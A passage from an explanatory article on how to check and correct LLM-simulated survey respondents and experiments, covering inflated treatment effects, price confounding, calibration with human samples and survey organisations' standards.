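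Elections offer a cleaner test, since nobody can know the result in advance. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day. (This measure gives large misses extra weight.) With only 14 races, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The test also lacks a simple baseline, such as the margin in each state's previous election, so it is hard to know whether the simulation added anything to what was already known.

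### Why some results look so much better

Favourable results are easy to find. An article from Harvard's Ash Center describes experiments in which even GPT-3.5 gave average answers close to those of human panels on subjects such as abortion and the Supreme Court, with similar patterns by age and gender. Morris and Leff (2026) say in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that their company's first test came within four points on frequently asked political questions. Simulations of a Chilean opinion survey were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust.

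These results are compatible with the failures above because most of them concern aggregates rather than individuals. The Ash Center's agents matched averages, which can be right even when the individual predictions are wrong. Morris and Leff report that their overall percentages resulted from many errors within subgroups. Even Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who report a failure in their title, found reasonable distributions when they asked for probabilities.

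Accuracy also depends on the type of question. Simulations do worse on questions that few pollsters have asked than on abortion or approval of the Supreme Court. Those are among the most heavily polled subjects in America, and people's politics predict their answers well. Simulations have also tended to match people better on neutral subjects than on sensitive ones such as racial diversity and gender equality.

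Accuracy is sometimes high because the question is easy. If 90% of people distrust an institution, predicting distrust for everyone is right 90% of the time. It also scores 0.95 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the prediction finds. The Chilean figure would be impressive if opinions were evenly divided, but not if they were this lopsided. Similarly, predicting that partisans vote for their own party's candidate would probably also do very well on the votes simulated in *Out of One, Many*.

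### A checklist

| Check | Compare with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | Most common answer; lookup table or regression on the same profile | The simulation does no better |
| Retest ceiling | The same people's answers two weeks later | People barely beat the baseline themselves |
| Individuals | Each person's own answers, within each question | An empty or shuffled profile does as well |
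| Distribution | A second human sample, in percentage points | Near-unanimous answers; too little spread |
| Subgroups | Each group's level and the gaps between groups | The total is right but the groups are wrong |
| Links between questions | The strongest human relationships; the coverage gap | Independent draws do as well |
| Stability | Other orders, wordings, models and runs | The range is wider than the difference that matters |
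| New questions | Human answers collected after the training data end | Accuracy falls sharply from familiar questions |

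## Checking simulated experiments: treatment effects and prices

Many people use simulations to predict the effect of a change, such as whether one message would persuade more people than another or how many customers would leave if the price rose. A simulation can describe a population well and still mispredict how that population would react to a change, so simulated experiments need separate checks.

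### Right levels, wrong effects

An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out of the estimated effect, as the earlier arithmetic showed. But even small errors can hide an effect if they differ between conditions. If a message raises support among people from 60% to 70%, a simulation that gives 65% for both groups is only five percentage points off in each, but it shows no effect.

Accuracy for individuals is no safeguard either. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, cite simulations of 11 behavioural economics experiments that predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects. The reason is that most effects are small compared with the differences between people. Researchers often state an effect d in standard deviations (SD) of people's answers. With two groups of equal size, the treatment accounts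 for this share of the variation in answers:

share = d² / (d² + 4)

For an effect of 0.10 SD, the share is 0.25%. A simulation could ignore such a treatment completely and lose almost no individual-level accuracy.

Interactions, where a treatment's effect depends on another factor, seem even harder to simulate. *The AI interviewer* describes a project by Cui and others in which GPT-4 replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted effect sizes. Targeting, or choosing which message to send to which customers, depends on interactions, so a simulation that picks the best message overall may still be a poor guide to it.

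### Seventy experiments simulated with GPT-4

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported the correlation of 0.85 mentioned earlier. The final version of that working paper is Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, in the journal *Nature*. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. (The working paper had 476 effects and 105,165 participants.)

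Researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message or other stimulus from one condition, and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would respond. This is closer to third-person prediction than to role-play. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with human participants, so GPT-4 never had to forecast an effect directly. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Well-known open models also did well.

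GPT-4 might have memorised the results of published experiments. Many of these studies came out after its training data ended, and the correlation stayed high (0.90 in the working paper) for those that had not been published or posted online by then. This is good evidence that the model was not simply recalling results, though it does not show that GPT-4 predicts unfamiliar studies better, because the two sets contain different experiments. Newer models are harder to test this way. Hewitt points out that their training data include more recent studies and that some of these models search the web (Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). A fair test may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

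Some of the correlation could come from distinguishing experiments with large effects from those with small ones. A company choosing among five slogans, however, needs a ranking of treatments within one experiment. The closest evidence comes from megastudies, which compare many treatments for the same outcome. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Treatments in a megastudy are often alike, which probably makes them harder for anyone to rank.

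Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, highlights the finding that combining model and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. We would expect this if models and people make partly different mistakes. For example, averaging two forecasts cuts the typical error by 13% if their errors are unbiased, of the same typical size and correlated at 0.5. Bickley also notes that accuracy was good across demographic groups overall but somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

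Simulating individuals may not be necessary to predict an experiment's results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. This was a single experiment, but direct forecasts take much less computation than thousands of simulated answers and are worth trying alongside them.

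### Why correlation hides inflated effects

GPT-4 ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice their actual size. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports a smaller test in which the inflation was much worse. In the human experiment, four groups each read a different news-style message, about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, and a control group read none. Everyone rated federal spending in five areas, which gives 20 effects. The on-topic effects, such as that of the crime message on support for crime spending, averaged only 0.10 SD.

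The researchers used two open models to simulate 400 people in each message group. Some profiles included only demographics and partisanship. Others also included level of political engagement, personal values and specific disagreements with their party's usual views. The last column gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) over all 20 effects, before any adjustment to human totals.

| | Average on-topic effect (SD) | RMSE (SD) |
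|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | – |
| Qwen, demographic profile | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, extended profile | 0.39–0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, demographic profile | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, extended profile | 0.31 | 0.15 |

With demographic profiles, Qwen's treatment effects were more than six times too large, but their pattern correlated with the human pattern at 0.85. Extended profiles made the effects much less exaggerated and changed the correlation little (0.81 to 0.85).

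A correlation compares patterns after removing each list's average and scale. If x stands for the simulated effects and y for the real ones, then for any constant a and any positive b:

correlation(a + b × x, y) = correlation(x, y)

The invented example below shows what this can hide. Four messages have real effects of 0 to 6 percentage points, and three forecasters try to predict them.

| Message | Real effect | Every effect doubled | Same effect for all | No effect |
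|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| RMSE | | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The doubled forecast has a perfect correlation but the same RMSE as a forecast of no effect, because both miss every effect by exactly its size. Gui and Toubia note that, despite their high correlation, GPT-4's raw predictions for the American experiments had a large RMSE compared with human forecasters' predictions.

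The same baseline, a forecast of no effect, is useful for the framing test. If the four on-topic effects were all 0.10 SD and the other 16 were zero, its RMSE would be 0.045. The real effects vary more than that, but forecasting no effect would probably still have beaten every simulation in the table. The correlation of 0.85 may also have been fairly easy to achieve, since anyone would guess that a message about crime affects opinions on crime spending more than opinions on health care. A good comparison would be a forecast that assumes one fixed effect for the on-topic cases and zero for the rest.

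Researchers who report a correlation should therefore also report the RMSE and the slope from a regression of the real effects on the simulated ones:

slope = correlation × (SD of real effects / SD of simulated effects)

A slope of 1 means differences between simulated effects are the right size on average. If the correlation is 0.85 and the simulated effects are twice as spread out as the real ones, the slope is 0.43. A message that beats another by 10 points in the simulation should then beat it by about four points among people. A simple statistical correction is to shrink new predictions by a slope learned from similar experiments.

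Inflated effect sizes do little harm when a company only wants to drop the weakest of ten messages. They matter much more when a researcher uses the simulation to decide how many participants a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about 15.7 / d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). An effect of 0.10 SD requires 1,570 people per group, but a researcher relying on Qwen's estimate of 0.64 SD would recruit 38. The study would then have about a 7% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the message did nothing. Even a twofold overestimate would make the planned sample a quarter of the size needed.

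The reason the effects are so large is less clear. One plausible explanation is that a model gives a lot of weight to whatever is in the prompt, and in a simulated experiment the prompt contains little besides the profile, the message and the question. Real participants skim the message, and many already have an opinion on the subject. The improvement from extended profiles fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

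### When a new price changes everything else

Gui and Toubia describe a problem that can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, not just inflate its size. In an experiment with people, random assignment makes those who see a high price similar, on average, to those who see a low one. A simulated shopper has no income or shopping history beyond what the prompt states, so the model can fill in different details about the shopper and the shop at each price. Statisticians call it confounding when something else changes along with the treatment and its effect gets mixed up with the treatment's.

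Gui and Toubia took a popular product from each of 40 grocery categories and set 11 prices for it, from zero to twice the regular price. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at the product at one of these prices and asked what the product had cost the last time. The model's answer rose with the current price, even though a randomly set price cannot change what a customer paid in the past. Its answers about the price of a rival brand and the number of days until the product expired also rose with the current price.

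The researchers then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, repeating the question 50 times for each product and price. They put the same question to 991 Americans, who saw each product at a randomly chosen price. People were less willing to buy as the price rose. In the model's answers, willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

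An example with invented effects shows how this can happen. A shopper has a 50% chance of buying a pack of cola at its regular price of $8.26, and each dollar off that price raises the chance by 8 percentage points. Each dollar off a rival brand lowers it by 6 points, and a close expiry date lowers it by 20.

| Situation | Chance of buying |
|---|---|
| Regular price, $8.26 | 50% |
| $4.26, nothing else changes | 82% |
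| $4.26, and the rival brand is $3 cheaper | 64% |
| $4.26, the rival is $3 cheaper and the expiry date is close | 44% |

The experiment asks about the second row. If the model fills in a cheaper rival and old stock whenever it reads a low price, its answer belongs in the last row, and a price cut of almost half appears to lose customers. The same sum can be written as a slope:

estimated slope = true slope + covariance(U, price) / variance(price)

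U is the combined influence of everything except price on the purchase. The true slope is −8 points per dollar. Between the two prices, U falls by 38 points while the price falls by $4, which adds 9.5 points per dollar to the estimated slope, making it +1.5.

Gui and Toubia express the difference in the notation of causal inference. An experiment measures P(buy | do(price)), the chance of buying when somebody sets the price regardless of circumstances. A model trained mostly on descriptions of ordinary life may instead estimate P(buy | price), the chance of buying among shoppers who see that price in the ordinary course of shopping. The two can differ because a very low price in an ordinary shop usually has a reason.

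They also argue that better models cannot remove the problem. If a researcher uses the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers, no model can answer both correctly. This is true, but it matters less for a researcher who only asks the experimental question. That researcher needs a model that interprets the prompt as that question, and a more capable model might do so without help.

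The evidence for the mechanism is also partly indirect. The model filled in the background facts and made the purchase decisions in response to separate prompts, so the study doesn't show that the shifting facts caused the odd demand curve. The human participants didn't know the rival's price or the expiry date either. They could have guessed too, but their demand still fell as the price rose.

Confounding should be worst with treatments that carry information about the world, such as prices, delivery times or long guarantees. A persuasive message gives the model less information about who is reading it, which may be one reason why GPT-4 simulated message effects well but GPT-4o mini produced a misleading demand curve. Researchers can easily check for confounding by asking the model to fill in a few background facts under each condition. If facts that the treatment shouldn't affect differ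 between conditions, the simulated groups aren't comparable.

### What the remedies cost

Gui and Toubia tried to fix this by stating the background in the prompt. They created 500 simulated customers per product and kept their demographics the same at every price. The demand curve improved but still didn't match people's.

For cola, they also fixed the price of a rival brand at $8.26. The simulated customers then bought the cola when it cost no more than the rival and refused it when it cost more. Real shoppers vary more, because many don't check the rival's price and some prefer one brand even when it costs more. Giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions is called focalism. Varying the rival's price across simulated customers would smooth the demand curve, but the results would no longer describe any particular shop.

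Adding personal traits has a similar drawback. A separate panel of Americans had also taken the pricing study and answered many questions about themselves, so Gui and Toubia could add the traits step by step. The error is the average gap between the simulated and human shares of buyers across all products and prices.

| Profile | Number of facts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
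| Plus how readily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Plus impatience and attitudes to risk and loss | 19 | 0.148 |
| Plus financial literacy and numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| Plus decision style, environmental attitudes and personality | 30 | 0.193 |

One closely related fact cut the error by more than half, but most of the facts added later increased it. The researchers suggest focalism as the reason. They added the facts in only one order, so a few unhelpful facts, rather than the profile's growing length, could also have caused the increase. A researcher without human answers to compare against could not have known to stop at 15 facts.

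Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. They explain in the prompt that the price is "randomly and uniformly drawn" from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the design. This reduced the average error by 1% to more than 60% for a series of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

Explaining the experiment may not account for the whole gain, because the new prompt changed two other things. It replaced "You, AI, are a customer" with a request to predict customers' behaviour as an expert, and third-person prediction sometimes does better by itself. It also gave the lowest and highest prices. If these were zero and twice the regular price, as in the rest of the study, the regular price was halfway between them, a hint that people in the survey did not get. Testing the expert role and the price range separately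 would show how much the description of the experiment adds.

Telling the model about the experiment has a drawback too. Researchers normally hide the design from participants to keep them from behaving the way they think is expected. A model told that the price is the treatment can apply the textbook rule that people buy less when prices rise, so a downward-sloping curve is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the product. The risk is greater for treatments whose direction of effect nobody knows in advance.

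Assuming that everything else stays fixed is also wrong for some business decisions. If the cost of sugar is about to rise for every drinks company, a company that raises its prices will probably see its rivals do the same, and a forecast that keeps rivals' prices fixed will overstate the lost sales. The prompt should specify whether other prices change too.

Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on people's answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. They repeated this with each group serving once as the test group, both with and without a description of the experiment in the prompt.

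| GPT-4o mini | Tested without the description | Tested with the description |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned without the description | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned with the description | 0.130 | 0.113 |

An average error of 0.532 is worse than answering 50% every time, which can't be off by more than 0.50. The description helped, but human data helped far more. The description became more useful when the training data also included 10,000 Amazon purchase records, which include only decisions to buy. The error was then 0.233 without the description at either stage and 0.120 with it at both.

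The low error on unseen product groups is encouraging, but it should be compared with a simple baseline. The model could have learned roughly how many people buy an average product at each multiple of its regular price, and that average may predict purchases well without any knowledge of the new products. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues give broader evidence in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Training models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments also improved predictions for studies that were not in the training data.

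### How much people would pay

Companies often want to know people's willingness to pay, which is the highest price someone would pay for a product or the most they would add for a feature. Simulated ratings of purchase intention, such as those Maier and colleagues get from semantic similarity rating, don't measure this. To estimate it, the researcher has to vary the price, which brings back the risk of confounding.

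The usual method is to offer choices between options with different features and prices, then fit a logit model, which estimates how much each feature and each euro affects the choice. Suppose a view from a hotel room adds 0.6 to the room's score and each extra euro subtracts 0.02. The willingness to pay for the view is the ratio of the two:

0.6 / 0.02 = €30

At a premium of €30, the gain from the view equals the loss from the higher price, so people choose each room half the time.

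Because this is a ratio, inflating both effects equally doesn't change it. If a simulation doubles both, the answer is still €30 (1.2 / 0.04). But if it gets the effect of the view right and halves people's sensitivity to price, the answer doubles to €60 (0.6 / 0.01). Confounding that weakens the effect of price therefore makes people look willing to pay more than they really are.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used this method on models acting as travel assistants. The amounts implied by their choices tended to be higher than economists' estimates for people. This could be because the models gave too little weight to price or too much to the features. The models were choosing on a traveller's behalf, so the result is only indirect evidence about simulated customers.

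Brand, Israeli and Ngwe report more favourable results in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, where simulated willingness to pay was comparable to estimates from studies with people. Fine-tuning on earlier survey data improved the estimates for new features of a familiar product, but not for new product categories or for differences between customer segments. The finding on new categories is less optimistic than Gui and Toubia's test on unseen product groups, but the tasks differ. Predicting how many people buy at a given price is easier when products have similar demand curves, whereas the value of a feature may have no counterpart in another category.

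*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) studied a related quantity, the payment people would require to give up a digital or traditional good. Accuracy varied between goods and between demographic groups. Adding information about the person beyond demographics improved accuracy considerably, while changing the temperature or prompting strategy made little difference.

A good estimate for one product is therefore weak evidence about another. Miller quotes a similar warning from Stanford researcher Nicole Meister: someone who thinks self-driving cars are bad probably distrusts other technology, but someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries. Before pricing a new product, a company should compare the simulation with human choices about products in the same category. It should check each product separately, because an average can hide estimates that are far too high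 for some products and too low for others.

Estimates based on people's hypothetical choices have the same weakness as stated purchase intentions, so a simulation that matched them perfectly could still suggest too high a price.

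## Correcting a simulation with human data, and deciding what it may be used for

Comparing a simulation's answers with people's answers shows how accurate it was on those questions. For a new question, a researcher can assume that the simulation will be about as accurate, or can ask a small sample of people and use their answers to correct the simulated result. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call the assumption heuristic validation and the correction statistical calibration.

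### Relying on a track record

Heuristic validation is common. Some researchers, for example, found that models' choices in trust games changed in the same direction as people's, and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and others to set out what would have to be true for simulated answers to replace human ones safely:

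- The model must not have trained on the questions used to test it, or on others of the same kind. Otherwise its success may be partly memory, and developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data.
- The model's errors must not distort the quantity that the researcher wants. Errors that cancel in an overall average, for example, can still distort the gap between two groups.

High accuracy does not guarantee the second condition. In one test with artificial data, labels that were 90% accurate produced a regression estimate that was off by roughly 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

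The main objection to heuristic validation is that nobody can confirm this condition for a new question without human answers to it. Random sampling partly solves the memory problem. If a researcher lists every scenario of interest, such as all combinations of stakes and numbers of players in a game, and tests a random selection with people, the model's accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list. The estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but it doesn't extend to scenarios outside the list.

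These are conditions for a guarantee, which many decisions don't need. A model that ranked messages well in dozens of experiments will probably rank similar messages reasonably well. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work but not for confirming a hypothesis.

### Correcting an average

Statistical calibration does not assume that the model is accurate. It assumes that the people in the human sample come from the same population as the simulated profiles, or that weights make up the difference, and that the model did not train on their answers. For an average, the correction is:

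corrected estimate = average simulated answer over all profiles + (average human answer − average simulated answer, both among the people sampled)

Suppose a model simulates many thousands of residents, and 58% of them say yes to the road charge. The researcher also asks 500 real residents, and 50% say yes, but the model had predicted 57% for those same 500. The corrected estimate is 58% + (50% − 57%) = 51%.

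If the true share is μ and the model overstates it by b on average, the simulated average is μ + b and the human-minus-simulated gap is −b. Adding the gap to the simulated average gives μ however large b is, apart from sampling error.

The result is one point above the human figure because the model expected slightly less support among the 500 people than in the whole population. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too few supporters, and the correction makes up for that. How much this hint deserves to count depends on how well the model predicts individuals, so a better version gives it a weight λ:

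estimate = average human answer + λ × (average simulated answer over all profiles − average simulated answer among the people sampled)

A weight of 1 gives the 51% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model and gives 50%.

### How many people a simulation is worth

With unlimited simulated answers and n people, the variance of the weighted estimate is:

variance = (σ_h² − 2λρσ_hσ_s + λ²σ_s²) / n

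Here σ_h and σ_s are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them across individuals on this question. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_h / σ_s, and putting that back into the formula gives:

smallest variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_h² / n

With the human answers alone, the variance of the estimate is σ_h² / n, so adding the simulation to n people's answers gives the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) people without it. The table applies this formula to 500 people, assuming that human and simulated answers have the same variance.

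| Individual-level correlation (ρ) | Worth with the best weight | Worth with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 people | 313 people |
| 0.5 | 667 people | 500 people |
| 0.7 | 980 people | 833 people |
| 0.9 | 2,632 people | 2,500 people |

Earlier tests of digital twins found a correlation of 0.2 between simulated and human answers. At that correlation, giving the simulation the best weight increases the effective size of the human sample by only 4%, and the unweighted correction is worse than using the human data alone because it adds more noise than information. At a correlation of 0.7, the best weight nearly doubles the effective sample size.

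A 4% gain may be worth less than the simulation costs. At the 1.1 cents per respondent mentioned at the start, 10,000 simulated respondents cost $110. With a correlation of 0.2, they replace about 20 human respondents in a sample of this size, who would cost $100 at $5 each. With a correlation of 0.7, they would replace about 440, who would cost $2,200.

Measured gains in effective sample size have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Another study started with 100 human answers and gained up to 14%. Slides on simulating people's diets, published by the National Academies, report a gain of about 15% from adding 10,000 simulated answers to those of 100 people. Under the formula for estimating an average, these gains correspond to a correlation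 of only a little over a third between simulated and human answers.

A human sample large enough to measure the model's error reliably may also be large enough to answer the question without the model. Hullman and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and think the correction best suits expensive, high-stakes research. They also point out that a method that is correct on average can still give a wrong estimate in any single sample.

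When a model gives probabilities, the researcher should use those probabilities in the formula rather than answers sampled from them, because random draws lower the correlation. As in any fair check, the people whose answers are used for the correction should not be those whose answers helped to choose the prompt.

### Groups and individuals stay uncorrected

The correction fixes the average but does not change the individual predictions. In the example, the researcher learns that the model overestimated support among the 500 people by seven points, but not which residents it was wrong about. Subtracting seven points from everyone's probability would not change how the residents rank by predicted support.

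Correcting the overall figure can make the estimates for some subgroups worse. Suppose the model overstates support by 14 points among residents under 40 and is right about an equal number of older ones. Subtracting seven points from both groups' figures fixes the total, but leaves the younger group's figure seven points too high and makes the older group's seven points too low. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite a real case in which correcting the overall figure increased the bias for women by 58.5% and reduced it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

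A published figure for a group therefore needs a correction based on that group's own answers. A group that makes up 12% of a sample of 500 has 60 people, so its margin of error is about 13 points without the model's predictions. Experiments likewise need human participants in both the treatment and control groups, because the researcher has to correct each group separately.

### Trust, correct or walk away

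Tigre and Souto propose a procedure for companies to test simulated consumers separately for the errors of representation and measurement described earlier. Its checks run from cheap to expensive.

The check that takes the least work compares the simulated profiles with the company's customer records. Suppose half of the customers are rural but only 2% of a panel's 10,000 profiles are. Reweighting can correct the balance, but it relies so heavily on the few rural profiles that the panel becomes only as informative as about 780 equally weighted ones. The recommendation is to be cautious when this number is below 10% of the panel's actual size, and to give up when it is below 1%. A company that runs its own simulation can more easily fix the imbalance by writing more rural profiles.

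Next, the company runs the same profiles through several models and compares how they rank the customer segments. Strong disagreement is a reason to stop, but agreement is only weak evidence that the models are accurate. In one example, three models ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans by warmth towards the Democratic Party in the same order as people did. But three groups are easy to put in the right order, and the models' averages for Democrats were 55, 84 and 90, compared with 73 for people.

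The last check needs human answers. In each segment, the company regresses real answers on simulated ones and accepts a slope between 0.5 and 1.5. This slope equals the best weight λ, so if the real and simulated answers are equally spread, a correlation of 0.2 gives a slope of 0.2 and fails. The company should also compare the averages, because the slope doesn't detect a constant error. For example, a simulation that is 20 points too high for everybody has a slope of 1.

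When Tigre and Souto applied this check to digital twins of 2,058 Americans, the slopes for buying groceries at stated prices were 0.80 to 0.93, and the simulated purchase rate was 43.1%, compared with 44.1% for people. On tests of anchoring and of a common error in judging probabilities, the lowest slopes were 0.25 to 0.37. The slopes also fell to 0.21 to 0.28 when they treated high earners as the target. This drop is hard to reconcile with slopes of 0.87 to 0.90 across the income groups of the full sample, so it may reflect the method more than the twins.

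The thresholds are unvalidated rules of thumb, and the paper applies them inconsistently. For slopes outside the range, the text recommends abandoning the simulation, but the summary table recommends caution or correction.

The recommended correction accounts for people who don't reply to a survey. It requires a list of everyone invited. A statistical model predicts an answer for each person on the list, using the simulated answer as one of the predictors. The method then averages these predictions and adjusts the average by the prediction errors among those who replied, giving more weight to respondents from groups that seldom reply.

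To test it, the researchers took complete data and hid some of the human answers. When the chance of a reply depended only on recorded characteristics, the corrected averages were almost exactly right. When that chance depended on the answer itself, ratings of the political parties were off by more than five points out of 100, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the truth. If people who like a product are more willing to answer questions about it, extra simulated answers will not fix the result.

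The paper also retracts an earlier correction method by the same researchers. The term meant to adjust for the model's errors cancelled out of the formula, and the impressive results had come from the human answers. Anyone who reports a successful correction should therefore also report the results from the human sample alone.

### Testing draft questions before the survey

The most careful evidence for a modest use of simulation, helping to choose among draft survey questions, comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* The study used the Baltimore survey whose role-play prompt appeared earlier. In July 2026, before the new survey went out, the researchers registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions new that year. The predictions came from simulating 1,271 participants in the previous year's survey, each with a profile of 258 earlier answers. Then 1,161 people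 answered the real questions.

The researchers ranked the questions by their average answer, by how much answers varied, and by the difference between pairs of groups. The table gives the correlations between the simulated and human rankings, and between the rankings from two random halves of the human sample.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
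| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City minus county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black minus White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Full-time workers minus unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With the predictions exactly as registered, three of the six results passed the thresholds set in advance. A coding error had discarded valid answers to four questions, and when those answers were restored, the employment result passed too. The researchers report both versions.

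Memory is unlikely to explain the simulation's accuracy on average answers. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but excluding them raised the correlation for average answers to 0.80. Predicting each average from the most similarly worded question of the year before gave a correlation of only 0.22. For variance, though, that crude method reached 0.43, which was higher than the simulation's correlation.

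The group results are less useful than they look because they use signed differences. A simulation scores well if it predicts the direction of each difference, for example that city residents will report more trouble with vacant lots and less satisfaction with local businesses. To find the questions that best separate two groups, a designer needs to know the size of each difference. The correlation for size was 0.48 for city and county, and between −0.05 and 0.12 for the other pairs.

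The simulated percentages were far from the human ones. When asked about walking, 85% of simulated residents chose "a few times a week", compared with 16% of people. Only 4% of simulated residents reported knowing nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of people. The study also didn't test whether simulated respondents detect confusing wording, or whether a designer who used the rankings would end up with a better questionnaire.

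### How much evidence each use needs

Drafting survey questions requires the least checking against human data, because a person reads each suggestion and can ignore a bad one. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models could speed up work on open-ended questions. As its title suggests, simulated answers can differ from real ones, but they may still show that a question invites one-word replies. Researchers can also use simulated respondents to find mechanical faults, such as a rule that skips the wrong question.

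A researcher who uses a simulation in piloting, to help decide which questions or designs go forward, needs evidence that it ranks similar items correctly. The Baltimore study is a good example to follow, because any survey that adds questions can register predictions first. The researcher should still pilot the shortlisted items with people.

Before a simulation is used to forecast an effect, it needs a record of accuracy on similar experiments, including on the size of the effects. A statistically significant result in a simulation is very weak evidence that people would show the same effect. Hullman and colleagues note that in the replications by Cui and others mentioned earlier, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas work. At those rates, the simulation would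 pass about eight of them along with about 75 of the 90 that don't, so an idea that passed would be no more likely to work than one chosen at random. Ranking ideas by predicted effect size, or averaging the model's forecasts with people's, is more promising, but the idea chosen still needs a trial with people.

To publish an estimate of what the public thinks, a researcher needs a human sample that represents the public. Correcting the simulation with that sample can then make the estimate more precise, and the researcher has to calculate the margin of error from the corrected estimate's variance.

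Simulations need to be most accurate when they are used to decide about a particular person, and correcting an average doesn't help with that. In the slides on diet, people with identical demographic profiles eat very differently, and the models can't tell them apart. Even the richest profiles in Park's study led to wrong answers more than a quarter of the time. That may be good enough for choosing who gets a leaflet, but not for refusing someone a loan, a job or a treatment. In those cases, the person can usually be asked directly and should be able to contest a mistake.

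### Where the profession stands

Pew does not publish synthetic opinion. Deane (2026) states the rule in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*as "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," though Pew uses AI to write code and sort open-ended answers into categories. Pew's own test of digital twins supports the rule, and Smith (2026) answers the question in the title *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* with "Not really." Kennedy, a Pew researcher, adds in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that pollsters may misunderstand what is happening in the public if they stop asking people and assume that AI knows the answer.

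NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also holds that human data remain essential (*Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*), but it does not oppose using AI in surveys. Yan (2026), in *Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection*, argues that the threat is irresponsible use, and that human oversight is necessary but insufficient unless established survey methods govern how researchers use the tools. Both organisations collect human answers, and NORC sells access to a panel, so they have both expertise and an interest in the outcome.

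The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has gone furthest towards formal rules. In March it proposed a revision of its code (AAPOR, 2026) that would require researchers to identify AI-generated cases in any study of public opinion and would reserve the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. At least one release has already used the word "poll" for synthetic data and explained only at the bottom that its respondents were artificial agents, according to 50+1 (2026), a polling site that does not collect synthetic polls.

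The AAPOR task force's guidance, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless leaves room for simulation. According to Ricottone's notes, the report distinguishes between testing a questionnaire before it goes out, filling in missing answers afterwards, and creating synthetic data.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, a 2025 paper by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, argues for the method, although the evidence it reviewed was thin. Only one of 53 studies had compared a model's predictions on new scenarios with predictions made by people. The Baltimore researchers cite the paper in support of using simulations to design studies while still basing estimates on human answers. This conflicts little with Pew's rule, which is about published opinion.

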